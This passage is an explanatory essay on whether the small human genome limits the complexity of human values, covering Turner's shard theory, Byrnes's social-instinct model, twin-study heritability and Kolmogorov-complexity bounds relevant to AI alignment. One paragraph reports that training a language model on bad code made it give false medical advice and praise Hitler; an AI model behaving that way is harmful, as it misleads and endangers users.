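The middle estimate of 1.6 MB is about 13 million bits, so evolution could have made at most 13 million independent yes-or-no choices about innate drives. That is a lot of room for hunger, fear and social instincts, but very little compared with 100 trillion synapses.

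Even under this limit, a genome can give a child more preferences than it could specify individually. Making children copy their parents' tastes could take few bits and give each child a thousand preferences, but the genome wouldn't determine what they were, and a child adopted into another family would acquire different ones. To set a thousand yes-or-no preferences independently, whatever the parents liked, the genome would need at least 1,000 bits. Even one exception, such as copying parents in everything except their taste in food, would need an additional instruction.

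## Turner's argument that the genome cannot specify most values directly

Even if an inborn preference takes few bits to record, it can affect behaviour only if the developing brain connects it to what it is about. In 2022 Alex Turner, then a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, argued that the genome can't specify this connection directly for most human values, because people learn what death, family and social status are, and the genome can't fix in advance which neurons will represent them.

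### The argument, step by step

1. A person's model of the world is probably in the cortex, where the fine wiring is roughly random at first. Concepts such as death form there through experience. (Turner thinks this premise is enough for his argument but not strictly necessary.)
2. The neurons that end up representing a concept therefore differ from person to person. Even the general area that handles language varies.
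3. An inborn circuit has to connect to particular neurons. It can connect to cells whose position development fixes, such as those that carry signals out of the retina.
4. The genome can therefore build a circuit that responds to the sight of a cute face and releases a reward. It can't build one that responds whenever a person thinks about death, and only then.

Turner applies this argument to many thoughts, including those about seeking power, cheating on a partner, being scammed, and meeting someone of higher status. If he is right, the genome can't attach a reward or a fear directly to any of these thoughts. He reached this view by comparing the genome with a programmer who wants an AI to value trees. The AI will learn a concept of trees during training, but nobody can write code beforehand to find it, because nobody knows which parts of the network will hold it.

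Steven Byrnes imagined a genome that wires neurons 89,642 and 976,387 of the temporal lobe to the brain's fear circuits, to make everyone afraid of death. He gave this example in the discussion of *The heritability of human values* (2022), an essay by the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller. The wiring would work only if the concept of death formed in exactly those neurons in everyone. Byrnes accepts that most people may store the concept in the same part of the temporal lobe, perhaps even to within a millimetre. But young children have no concept of death yet, and some cultures might have two concepts of it.

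Turner rejects the suggestion that concepts end up in predictable positions relative to one another because the visual system learns edges first, then shapes, then whole people. The brains of people born blind, Turner argues, have a very different layout. A circuit wired to the usual location of the concept of a person would miss it in them, yet they still care about other people.

In 2022 Turner put the chance that the genome has access to several such mental events at 3 to 8 per cent. In October 2024 he raised it to 30 per cent because of gradient routing, a way of training artificial networks that steers what they learn into chosen regions. Nobody has shown that the genome does this in the cortex. But if it does, some concepts would form in roughly predictable places, and the second step of his argument would be much weaker.

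### Addresses and storage

Turner's limit does not depend on how many bits the genome holds. By Zador's calculation, picking out one neuron among 100 billion takes about 37 bits, so the genome has room for millions of such addresses. But no single address would be right for everyone, even if all 775 MB of the genome were functional.

Turner doesn't argue from the genome's small size, since a short program can generate far more data than its own length. This point came up in the discussion of Miller's essay.

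More storage might help an inborn circuit recognise a concept by its activity or connections instead of its position, because a longer program could search more thoroughly. Turner concedes that evolution might find such a program given enough time, but considers it unlikely. Nobody has estimated how many bits it would need.

### What this leaves for the genome to specify

Turner concludes that the inborn machinery behind human values is simple compared with circuits that could detect high status directly. It consists of the brain's general architecture, its learning and reward systems, and settings that make different regions learn in different ways. Turner gives no figure in bits, so his conclusion is compatible with an estimate of a few hundred kilobytes to a few megabytes for innate drives.

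He extends the argument to biases, such as the tendency to keep investing in a failing project because of what it has already cost. A bias can look inborn because everyone nearby has it. In the 1960s, anthropologists and psychologists tested people in 16 societies on the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal. American undergraduates saw the lines as equal only when one was about a fifth longer than the other. The illusion had no measurable effect on San foragers in the Kalahari. The researchers suggested that growing up among rectangular buildings produces the illusion.

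Later in 2022, Turner and Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student in computer science, proposed shard theory to explain how people could acquire values if the genome doesn't install them directly. They describe values as influences on decisions, or "shards", that become active in particular situations and grow out of "crude, genetically hard-coded reward circuitry". In an example from CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a friend's smile triggers a reward, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to visit the friend or tell a joke. After enough smiles, the person has a lasting tendency to seek out friends, although the genome contained no instruction about friendship.

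The argument about addresses is not enough to establish shard theory, because values could also form through imitation or reasoning. *Shard theory* (2024) compares the theory with research in psychology and neuroscience, and finds that the theory resembles conditioning but leaves out top-down influences on what people learn to value.

Turner says that shard theory owes an enormous amount to Byrnes's account of the brain, but Byrnes objects to calling the reward circuitry "crude". He thinks it is intricate, though still far simpler than what people learn to want. The circuitry would take thousands of lines of pseudocode by his estimate, while everything an adult likes or wants might take millions or billions. A person can like a brand of chocolate, a river, a neighbour and 5,000 other things without having a gene for each. Genes that affect taste help explain why someone likes the chocolate,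 and a first kiss on the riverbank might help explain why they like the river.

### Inborn detectors as teachers

Turner's argument still allows the genome to influence learned concepts indirectly, and imprinting is a well-understood example. A newly hatched chick follows any large object that moves nearby, which is normally its parent. While following, it learns what the parent looks like in detail, and from then on it follows only the parent. Because the inborn detector responds to any large moving object, a chick can also imprint on a person or a glider.

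The inborn part of people's fear of snakes and spiders may be only a tendency to notice shapes that look like these animals. Because the animals attract attention, people are more likely to learn to fear them.

Byrnes calls the general difficulty the symbol grounding problem. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), he proposes a solution, which works as follows in the case of spiders.

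1. A brainstem circuit detects a small, skittering shape and triggers a jolt of arousal. It makes mistakes: a centipede may set it off, and a venomous spider that keeps still may not.
2. The same detection draws the eyes and attention to the shape. The cortex is now thinking about the spider and no longer, for example, daydreaming about Taylor Swift.
3. A learning circuit, probably in the striatum or amygdala, takes the cortex's current activity as its input and the arousal as the correct answer. It adjusts until it can predict one from the other.
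4. Later, the word "spider" or the thought of a certain corner of the basement produces similar activity in the cortex. The learning circuit responds and triggers arousal, although no spider is in sight.

The learning circuit learns from whichever neurons are active when the detector fires, wherever they are, so no inborn circuit has to find the concept of a spider. Without attention, the circuit might learn to associate the jolt with an unrelated thought, such as one about Taylor Swift. Byrnes also thinks that the circuit stops learning while a person is only imagining things, so that daydreams don't corrupt it.

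Another of Turner's critics argued that evolution had largely avoided the problem. Animals had circuits that regulated hunger, fear and other bodily states long before they had a cortex. The cortex learns partly by predicting signals from the body, so its concepts are tied to those older circuits from the start. For example, thinking about a dangerous-looking person with a weapon can set off a bodily fear response. Turner agreed that some of this probably happens, but he knew of no evidence that it gives the genome access to abstract concepts.

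Turner accepts imprinting too, because the chick's detector relies on what the senses pick up directly. He doubts that the same method would work for something like being cheated. Every detector he thought of that might reliably accompany the thought "this person is cheating me" seemed implausible. Yet people care a great deal about punishing cheats.

### How a social instinct could reach its target

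Byrnes tries to explain how crude detectors could give rise to compassion, which has an abstract target. In his proposal, inborn circuits respond to human faces, voices and ways of walking, and switch on a signal in the steering part of the brain that means roughly "thinking of another person". As with spiders, learning extends the signal to people who aren't present.

The signal briefly makes the cortex ignore the state of the person's own body. If Zoe has just walked in looking tense, the concepts of feelings that then become active are ones the cortex associates with her. A learning circuit that has trained only on the person's own feelings now responds to hers. The steering part receives the signals "thinking of another person" and "displeasure" together, and the combination represents another person's displeasure.

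A third signal records whether the other person is a friend or an enemy, and a fourth, arousal, how much is at stake. Written as a formula, the proposal is roughly

reward = arousal × friendliness × the other person's apparent pleasure,

where friendliness is positive for friends and negative for enemies. A friend's pleasure is then rewarding, which is compassion, and so is an enemy's pain, which is spite. The rule takes one line of pseudocode, although the detectors and learning circuits that it depends on need instructions of their own.

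The same rule could produce a desire for admiration. The detectors respond strongly when someone makes eye contact or says "hey", which people usually do while thinking about the person they are addressing. A person would therefore learn to seek moments when others feel pleased with them in particular. Byrnes thinks this desire is central to the pursuit of status. If he is right, the genome can make people care about status without any circuit that detects status.

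This method works only for targets that affect the senses or the body. According to Byrnes, social instincts can respond directly to what another person seems to feel, but not to what that person sees or thinks. If Zoe is looking at a saxophone, the steering part of the brain cannot use that information, because none of its signals represents saxophones. The genome may therefore be unable to specify many preferences directly, even if it has more than enough bits.

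Byrnes is confident about the detectors and the learning circuits, but describes the specific social instincts as speculative and "oversimplified at best". He cites one experiment in which rats chose the arm of a T-shaped maze that helped another rat, and a second in which rats freed trapped rats, but only those they felt friendly towards. These results show that rats help flexibly, depending on the relationship, as his rule predicts. However, he also offers a simpler explanation in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, which is that rats may squeak in a certain way when happy and other rats may find the sound rewarding. The full rule would also predict that rats go out of their way to harm rats they dislike, but Byrnes found no clear evidence of this.

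### Miller's critique

Miller objected that shard theory comes close to treating the newborn mind as a blank slate. He first argued that Turner misunderstood evolution. A genome can build an organ without having to locate it in the adult body. Selection spreads genes that happen to build a better heart or retina, and it should do the same for genes that build a better fear of death. In his view, being unable to imagine how a genome could do this is not evidence that it can't.

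Pope and Turner replied that they accepted that genes shape values and were discussing how. Evolution can favour genomes that tend to produce people who care more about their own group, but Pope and Turner argued that it can't specify a circuit that responds only to a particular learned concept. A heart, unlike a learned concept, develops in the same place in everyone.

Miller answered that animals track predators, mates and offspring so well that the details of brain development can't be much of a constraint. He cited jumping spiders, whose extra eyes detect predators behind them, as evidence of how thoroughly evolution can guard against death. Turner doubted that such successes could settle the question, because failures are hard to notice. He imagined frogs that learn a certain underwater current is dangerous but can't sense any sign of it beforehand. Evolution might be unable to give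 them an inborn aversion to the current, and biologists who studied the frogs' many other adaptations would never know this one was missing.

Miller's second criticism was that differences in values are partly genetic. He put the heritability of political values at about 40 per cent and listed evidence of genetic influence on religious belief, moral intuitions, food preferences and much else.

Most such figures come from twins. Identical twins share essentially all of their DNA, and fraternal twins share about half of the DNA that varies between people. If r₁ is the correlation between identical twins on some trait and r₂ is the correlation between fraternal twins, the simplest estimates are

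heritability = 2(r₁ − r₂)

shared environment = 2r₂ − r₁.

The second line measures how much growing up in the same family makes people alike. For example, correlations of 0.66 and 0.415 give a heritability of 0.49 and a shared environment of 0.17. The largest meta-analysis found these same averages in 2015, according to *Missing compared to what* (2018). The meta-analysis covered almost 18,000 traits in 2,748 publications, with about 14.6 million pairs of twins. *Celebrating a Century of Research in Behavioral Genetics* (2023) gives the average heritability for behavioural traits as about 50 per cent. Miller described the effect of shared environment as typically negligible, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 17 per cent.

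Studies of traits closer to values report similar heritabilities. *Attachment and Political Personality are Heritable and Distinct Systems* (2024) cites heritabilities of 45 per cent for anxious attachment in adult relationships and 39 per cent for avoidant attachment, with no effect of shared environment. It also lists several studies that found political ideology to be substantially heritable. *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits* (2024) reports that personal values are about as heritable as personality traits, whose heritability Miller puts at about 40 per cent.

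Miller also argued that heritability tends to rise with age, and that this contradicts a theory in which genes set up a few rewards before birth and people learn the rest from experience. The rise is well documented for intelligence, but it may not hold for political attitudes. *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation* (2025) compared twins from adolescence to adulthood. Genetic differences in authoritarianism stayed fairly constant across the age groups, and an apparent increase for social dominance, a preference for hierarchy between groups, was not statistically significant.

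Twin estimates of heritability can also be too high when twins influence each other. Card, Rothstein and Yi (2026), in *Heritability and social interaction in labor market outcomes*, studied earnings in the United States, including the part that depends on which firm a person works for. The estimated heritability of that part fell substantially when they excluded twins who worked at the same firm. Estimates for political and religious views could have the same error, since twins talk to each other about them.

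### Why heritability is not a count of bits

Even if every twin estimate is accurate, genes can affect a value without specifying it. Byrnes imagines a woman whose inborn rewards make authoritarian ideas appealing. As a sheltered child she never encounters such ideas, but she is drawn to them when she encounters them as an adult. Her attitude is then partly genetic, although no gene specifies a political view, and the influence of her genes grows with age. Turner makes a similar point about mathematical ability, which is heritable. Since evolution had little reason to select for it, he thinks genes probably affect it through general settings for learning.

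Pope guesses that genes account for about half of the variation in a typical trait, values included. He says shard theory rules out extreme genetic determinism but doesn't predict any particular heritability. The twin studies therefore refute the claim that genes have no influence on abstract values, but he and Turner don't make that claim.

Heritability is the variation in a trait that goes with genetic differences between people, divided by all the variation in that trait. Moore and Shenk (2016) stress that it describes variation within a group. A high heritability for eye colour doesn't show how DNA produces an eye, or even whether it does. In *Heritability* (2025), Byrnes gives the example of the number of arms a person has, which has low heritability. Genes cause people to grow two arms, but most people without two arms probably lost one in an accident.

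The ratio can also be high for a trait that genes affect only through other people's behaviour. Byrnes quotes a thought experiment by the sociologist Christopher Jencks in which a society despises red-haired children and their families and schools neglect them. If the neglect lowered their IQ scores, genes for red hair would look like genes for low intelligence.

Suppose one inborn drive takes a megabyte of DNA to specify and everyone has the same megabyte. Genetic differences then explain none of the variation in the drive, so its heritability is zero, or undefined if the drive doesn't vary. Now suppose a second drive differs between people only because one DNA letter comes in two versions. Its heritability could be 100 per cent, although specifying the version takes only 1 bit.

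Twin studies can detect only the effects of DNA that differs between people, so they miss whatever instructions for hunger, fear and attachment all humans share. For example, Miller cites a heritability of about 45 per cent for obesity, which partly reflects differences in how strongly people respond to food. But almost everyone gets hungry, so the heritability of having a hunger drive at all is close to zero, however much DNA it takes to build one.

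## Whether a small genome makes human values simple

Innate drives probably take up a few megabytes of the genome at most, and the whole functional genome about 85 MB. If only the information in the genome counts, human values can't be more complicated than that, which would make the complexity of value thesis doubtful. But the genome produces values only together with an environment, and the information in the environment may count too.

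### Simulating people from their genomes

Roger Dearnaley's *Kolomogorov complexity of human values* gives the most direct argument. Suppose a computer with unlimited power had the human genome, the genomes of enough crops to feed a farming society, and basic facts such as the climate and the abundance of the chemical elements. It could simulate a human body atom by atom, and then whole societies. Researchers could study the simulated people and the networks in their brains until they knew human values as precisely as they liked.

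The starting data come to roughly 10 GB. Dearnaley concludes that human values, apart from what history and social context add, are at most about as complex as the human genome. He thinks this bound could be ten to a hundred times too high, because most DNA probably does very little and some of the rest can be predicted from the fact that the organisms carrying it survive. Dividing the genome's 775 MB by ten to a hundred gives a range of 8 to 78 MB, and the upper figure is close to the estimates from evolutionary constraint.

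However, 10 GB is more than ten times the size of the human genome. The extra data describes the crops, climate and chemistry of the environment. The 10 GB doesn't include history, so a simulated society would invent its own religions, laws and music, and these would differ between runs. The simulation could reveal the range of values that people are capable of having, but to find the values of people alive today, researchers would also need to know which history took place.

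### Genome, environment and decoder

Let V be a complete list of what a person or society values, G the genome, and E the environment, meaning everything that experience, culture and chance supply. D is the decoder, the physics, chemistry and cell machinery that turn a genome and an environment into a person. If these together determine V, a program can produce V by first producing G and E and then running D on them. So

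K(V) ≤ K(G) + K(E) + K(D) + c,

where K is Kolmogorov complexity and c covers the few instructions that join the parts. The choice of programming language also changes K by a constant, which becomes negligible for very complex objects, as *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) explains.

The environment is likely to be by far the largest term. An hour of standard-definition video takes up roughly as much space as the genome, and a childhood lasts more than 100,000 hours. The genome's size therefore says very little about the total. What it does limit is the conditional complexity of values, given the environment and the decoder:

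K(V | E, D) ≤ K(G) + c.

A ten-line program illustrates the difference. It learns which tunes to like by watching people's faces:

```
scores = {}
for tune, face in experience:
    if tune not in scores:
        scores[tune] = 0
    if face == "smile":
        scores[tune] += 1
    if face == "frown":
        scores[tune] -= 1
for tune in scores:
    print(tune, scores[tune] > 0)
```

The program takes up about 250 bytes. Suppose we play it a million numbered tunes in order, and people in its town smile at some and frown at others according to customs as arbitrary as coin tosses. The program ends up with a list of a million likes and dislikes, which nobody could write in much less than a million bits, or 125 kilobytes. That is 500 times the length of the program. But anyone with a record of the smiles and frowns could reproduce the list by running the same ten lines of code on it.

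A copy of the program in another town, with different customs, would disagree with the original about roughly half a million tunes. A rich environment makes such complex preferences possible but doesn't guarantee them. If people smiled at every even-numbered tune and frowned at the rest, one line of code could describe the program's preferences, however long it listened.

### Simple generators, complicated values

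The ten lines work only if the program can already recognise a smile, an ability that a genome has to supply. In *The big picture of alignment talk part 1*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth uses detectors of about this size as a unit. According to one listener's summary, he argues that because the genome is small, the generators of human values that people can't learn from their environment amount to at most tens or hundreds of things like a fuzzy face detector.

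The listener asked whether Wentworth's argument contradicted the complexity of value thesis. He replied that it didn't, because the thesis is about values, while his argument is about their generators, which "take in lots of data from the real world and spit out values". He accepts that the values themselves are not algorithmically simple.

Wentworth's number of generators is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the size of the genome alone. The code that let an artificial network recognise handwritten digits took up about 8 kilobytes. If each innate detector took up the same space, the middle estimate of 1.6 MB for innate drives would have room for 200, which fits his range, but 85 MB would have room for about 10,000. His figure depends on most of the functional genome having nothing to do with motivation.

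Another commenter objected to setting aside genes as "mere biology". Thyroid disorders affect mood, and mood affects what people say they value. People might also have different values if they saw ultraviolet light, felt no pain in their skin, or went through adolescence in two days. In the inequality, the genes behind such traits can count as part of the decoder instead of the generators. That makes the generators look simpler, but an AI without a human body would still need information about what those genes do.

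### Values that the genome doesn't contain

One of Wentworth's critics pointed out that Stone Age and modern people have very similar genomes but differ in many of their values. The comparison is even cleaner within a single lifetime, because someone who gives up meat after reading about farming still has the same inherited genome. According to *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023), people often change their values, sometimes dramatically, because of conversations, reading, social pressure or a move into a new culture. The essay also calls utilitarianism, the view that people should maximise total well-being, a highly artificial doctrine that took thousands of years to invent.

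Wentworth thought it plausible that many values are cultural, but that his argument mostly still held, since culture is part of the environment. If researchers worked out the generators, they could give an AI data similar to what people in a particular culture receive, and the AI should arrive at values typical of that culture.

This is consistent with the inequality, but researchers must still decide which culture's data to use. The critic asked how an AI would judge between Stone Age and modern values, or between the many sets of values people hold today. The genome can't determine the answer, because it is compatible with all of these values.

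A bound from the genome is most informative about values that every culture shares. These can depend only on the genome, the decoder and what all human environments have in common, such as illness, parents and other people. That common part is much smaller than any one person's experience, but it still adds some information.

### Programs that nobody could run

Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program takes to run. For example, a program that plays perfect chess by listing every possible continuation of the game and choosing the best move would fit on a page, but no computer could finish running it. Programs that play well in practice are much longer because they store knowledge that saves computation.

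Dearnaley acknowledges that his simulation has the same problem. It would need a quantum computer able to simulate every atom in a human body, and enough of these computers to simulate a society. Shortcuts might reduce the computation required by many orders of magnitude and still leave it absurdly large.

With no limit on computation, there may be a shorter starting point than the genome. The laws of physics are probably short, and they produced both the genome and the environment. The short program that re-runs evolution, which Arbital excludes from its thesis, might be a Turing machine with only 100 states. By the formula used earlier for five-state machines, specifying a two-symbol machine of that size takes about 1,730 bits, or 216 bytes. If such a machine existed, the outright complexity of human values would be less than that of the ten-line program about tunes. Nobody knows whether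 such a machine exists, since it would have to pick out something like humanity from everything else that physics can produce.

For this reason Arbital states its thesis relative to "viable and acceptable real-world methodologies" for developing AI. Neither the Turing machine nor Dearnaley's simulation would qualify, so the thesis could be true even though both bounds are valid. The simulation would also create societies of people to study them, and Dearnaley sets aside their suffering for the sake of argument.

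Dearnaley therefore also estimates how much information about humans an AI slightly more capable than people would need before anyone could trust it with a task such as curing cancer. He bases his low estimate partly on zookeepers, who keep animals alive without simulating their genomes. Ten books on zookeeping and ten on veterinary medicine, each a thousand pages long, should be enough for one species. He puts these at about 100 MB, or 1 GB with many illustrations. At 3 kilobytes per page, the text alone would be 60 MB. He also estimates 100 MB for parenting, because even a handful of good books, about 10 MB, can make a noticeable difference to how well people raise their children.

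Dearnaley's high estimate is a hundred such books on each of a hundred subjects, including medicine, sociology and ecology. The text would take about 30 GB by the same count. He allows 100 GB, or 1 terabyte with illustrations, so his range is 10⁸ to 10¹² bytes.

Much of this is knowledge of how to look after people, not of what they value. A medical textbook would be nearly as long if people cared only about their health. The low end also assumes a modest standard of success, since some species don't breed in zoos. That estimate is close to the 85 MB of functional DNA only by coincidence, because one is based on pages of advice and the other on DNA letters that selection has protected.

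### Few dimensions and many examples

Another argument holds that human values are easy enough to learn because inborn motivation influences the rest of the brain through a limited number of signals. *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, a LessWrong post, starts from Byrnes's picture of a small steering system that sends these signals. It argues that an AI might be able to infer values from human behaviour if the signals reduce them to about 10 dimensions, but that "we are doomed" if there are 1,000.

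The numbers come from Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Inverse reinforcement learning means working out what someone wants from what they do. Abbeel and Ng assume that an expert's reward is a weighted sum of k known features. For a driver, the features might include whether the car has just hit another one and whether it is in the middle lane, and the weights say how much each matters. They prove that a program can do nearly as well as the expert after watching

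m ≥ [2k ÷ (ε(1 − γ))²] × ln(2k ÷ δ)

demonstrations. Here ε is the permitted shortfall in total reward and δ is the permitted chance of failure. The discount factor γ sets how much future rewards count, and a value of 0.99 corresponds to looking about 100 steps ahead.

With the post's values of ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, the formula gives 21 billion demonstrations for 1,000 features and 120 million for 10. The post describes this as a reduction by a factor of about 200 (more exactly, 177).

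The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't follow that anyone needs 20 billion demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng prove that this many are sufficient, but they don't prove that fewer would fail.

The post also wrongly treats ε = 0.1 as a tolerance of 10 per cent. Rewards can reach 1 at each step, so with γ = 0.99 the total can reach 1 ÷ (1 − 0.99), or 100. A shortfall of 0.1 is 0.1 per cent of that. For a tolerance of 10 per cent, ε should be 10, which cuts the number of demonstrations by a factor of 10,000.

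In a later paper, *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, Syed and Schapire prove a bound that grows only with the logarithm of k, so the difference between 10 and 1,000 features nearly disappears. They believe the same improvement applies to Abbeel and Ng's method. The table omits their theorem's small allowances for approximation errors.

| Formula and permitted shortfall | 10 features | 1,000 features | Ratio |
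|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 0.1% of the maximum | 120 million | 21 billion | 177 |
| Original, 10% of the maximum | 12,000 | 2.1 million | 177 |
| Later, 10% of the maximum | 11,000 | 19,000 | 1.8 |

The post's author was "not confident in the numbers" but confident in the direction. The later formula gives an effect in the same direction, but it is too small to matter. The post also suggests a better test. If values have about 10 dimensions, predictions of people's choices should stop improving much after about 150 comparisons between pairs of options.

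Even if that test succeeded, it would not show that values are simple, because the number of dimensions doesn't include the information needed to define each one. Ten weights at 16 bits each take up 20 bytes, and a thousand take up 2 kilobytes, but nearly all the information is in the features, which both theorems assume the learner already has. An AI with no concept of friendship would have to acquire one before it could learn how much weight friendship deserves.

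### A direction for goodness

One reader offered language models as further evidence that values are low-dimensional. Researchers have found that training a model to write bad code can also make it give false medical advice and support Hitler. Often a single direction in the model's internal activity, or a few, controls this change. A direction is a pattern of activity that researchers can turn up or down, and this one seems to run from good to evil.

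Another reader replied that models probably have only one direction, or very few, for elephants too. A single number still wouldn't explain elephants to an alien. The direction works because the rest of the model already contains the information about elephants, or about goodness. In a model whose activity has 4,096 dimensions, specifying a direction takes about 8 kilobytes at 16 bits per dimension. This is the conditional complexity of goodness given the model, which may itself take up 8 GB.

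The same reader criticised the low-dimensional argument more generally, arguing that people learn from "complicated and particular training data" even if their inborn reward functions are fairly simple. The length of a reward function is therefore a poor bound on the length of the values a mind acquires under it. The reader also doubted that the genetic bottleneck was needed to explain why values are simple, to the extent that they are, since any effective learning algorithm has to favour simple solutions.

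The first reader conceded that the direction alone doesn't describe goodness, but pointed out that the whole model contains a decent approximation of it. If the model has 8 billion parameters at 8 bits each, that approximation fits in 8 GB. This argument is valid, and 8 GB is an upper bound on the approximation's complexity because a trained model no longer needs its training data.

Smaller models give tighter bounds on narrower judgements. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes reward models, which predict which of a chatbot's answers people would prefer. The smallest has 0.6 billion parameters, or 600 MB at 8 bits each, slightly less than the capacity of the genome. On one test it scored 90 per cent on easy comparisons, 78 per cent on normal ones and 55 per cent on hard ones, where guessing would give about 50. A version with 1.7 billion parameters beat a 70-billion-parameter model on five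 of seven benchmarks. So a file about the size of the genome can hold a rough version of people's preferences about chatbot answers, along with considerable knowledge of language. But those preferences are only a small part of human values, and the model predicts them poorly in hard cases.

### Is 85 megabytes small?

Arbital claims that Frankena's list of things people value won't fit on one page of Python. At 3 kilobytes per page, 85 MB is about 28,000 pages. Writing that much at ten pages a day would take nearly eight years, and nobody could check the result by hand. Even the low estimate for innate drives, 0.1 MB, is 33 pages. The middle estimate, 1.6 MB, is about 530 pages, which a person could write but which is too long to call "a few simple rules".

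The size of the genome is therefore compatible with the complexity of value thesis, but it isn't evidence for it, because an upper bound of 28,000 pages would also hold if human values took only half a page to describe. Evidence for the thesis has to come from elsewhere, such as the fact that the items on Frankena's list don't seem to reduce to one another, or that biologists have traced a variety of drives to different circuits.

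The genome counts against the idea that inborn values are unboundedly complex, because whatever people share before they learn anything has a finite description that would fit on a memory stick. Learned values are finite too, since each person's values have to fit in a brain. If each of 100 trillion synapses stored one bit, a brain would hold 12.5 terabytes, and most of that would have to store other things, such as language, faces and motor skills.

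How worrying a given size is also depends on how much harm errors in the description would do. Dearnaley compares his estimate to a phone number with between a hundred million and a trillion digits, and asks whether dialling 99.9 per cent of them correctly would be good enough. He argues that knowledge about people has a small core of essentials and a great deal of secondary detail, so errors in the detail do less harm than errors in the core. For example, a medical student who forgets a rare syndrome is less dangerous than one who believes that strychnine cures colds.

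That seems right about medicine, and it weakens the claim that every part of human values is equally fragile. But an error rate of 0.1 per cent in 100 MB still leaves 100 kilobytes wrong, which is enough to include mistakes about the essentials. The harm depends on where the errors fall, and a count of megabytes doesn't measure that.

### An AI that already has human data

Arbital's thesis is about an AI that has to be complete "without further looking at humans". Today's AI systems have already been trained on an enormous amount of human writing, so the relevant quantity for them is K(V | H), the complexity of values V given human data H. A commenter on Dearnaley's essay suggested that the complexity of values given a snapshot of the internet would be much lower, and much more relevant to AIs trained on such data.

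H records what people say and do once they have their values, whereas the environment E in the earlier inequality is what they experience while acquiring them. An AI that has read thousands of complaints about boredom doesn't need to derive the dislike of repetition from the genome. With good enough data, the genome might add almost nothing.

*The Value of a Prompt* (2026) defines a version of Kolmogorov complexity in which a language model replaces the programming language and a program is the series of random choices made in generating text. Text that the model is likely to produce takes few bits to specify, and a prompt is valuable to the extent that it reduces that number.

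Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) measured the complexity of several tasks, though not of values, in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. They defined a task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it, and let the program use a language model without counting the model's length. With models of 3 to 32 billion parameters, programs as short as 151 kilobytes performed strongly on some of the tasks, which were mathematics, translation and following instructions. A program of that length is less than a ten-thousandth the size of the smallest model.

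The programs were this short partly because of earlier training. Models trained only to predict text could reach the same scores, but they typically needed programs of megabytes to gigabytes to reach their best performance. After further training as assistants, they needed far shorter programs. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also count only the length of the finished program, not the work of finding it. Each of their tasks had a scoring rule, but there is no agreed rule for scoring how well a program captures human values.

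Dearnaley likewise does not count a language model in his practical estimate, because companies will build such models anyway. To show how useful a species' records might be, he imagines humans trying to revive an extinct alien species from its genomes, books and internet. They would raise the first children with remote-controlled puppets, and ask a language model trained on alien text how the children were likely to feel. He puts the chance of a disastrous first attempt below 10 per cent, and thinks the humans would more likely than not soon do a better job than abusive alien parents. These are guesses, and the carers could start with a small group and try again. They would also remain in control throughout, whereas people might not remain in control of an AI more capable than themselves.

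Human data may also fail to distinguish between every version of a complex value, as Arbital warns. If the data settled all but 50 bytes (400 bits) of a 1,000-byte definition, 2⁴⁰⁰ definitions would fit the data equally well. More data of the same kind wouldn't help if it never included the cases that distinguish them.

A short description of human values also doesn't tell anyone how to make an AI act on them. Wentworth describes the central challenge of alignment as getting enough bits of information about human values to narrow down the search for a solution. One critic replied that bits are plentiful, since a camera pointed at almost anything in the modern world collects some. The critic thinks the difficulty is that nobody knows how to give an AI any particular goal, much as a fast connection to someone who speaks another language doesn't solve translation. Wentworth thinks this is the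 same problem, because data that can't narrow the search doesn't count as information about human values. On either view, reducing the number of bits would not be enough to align an AI.
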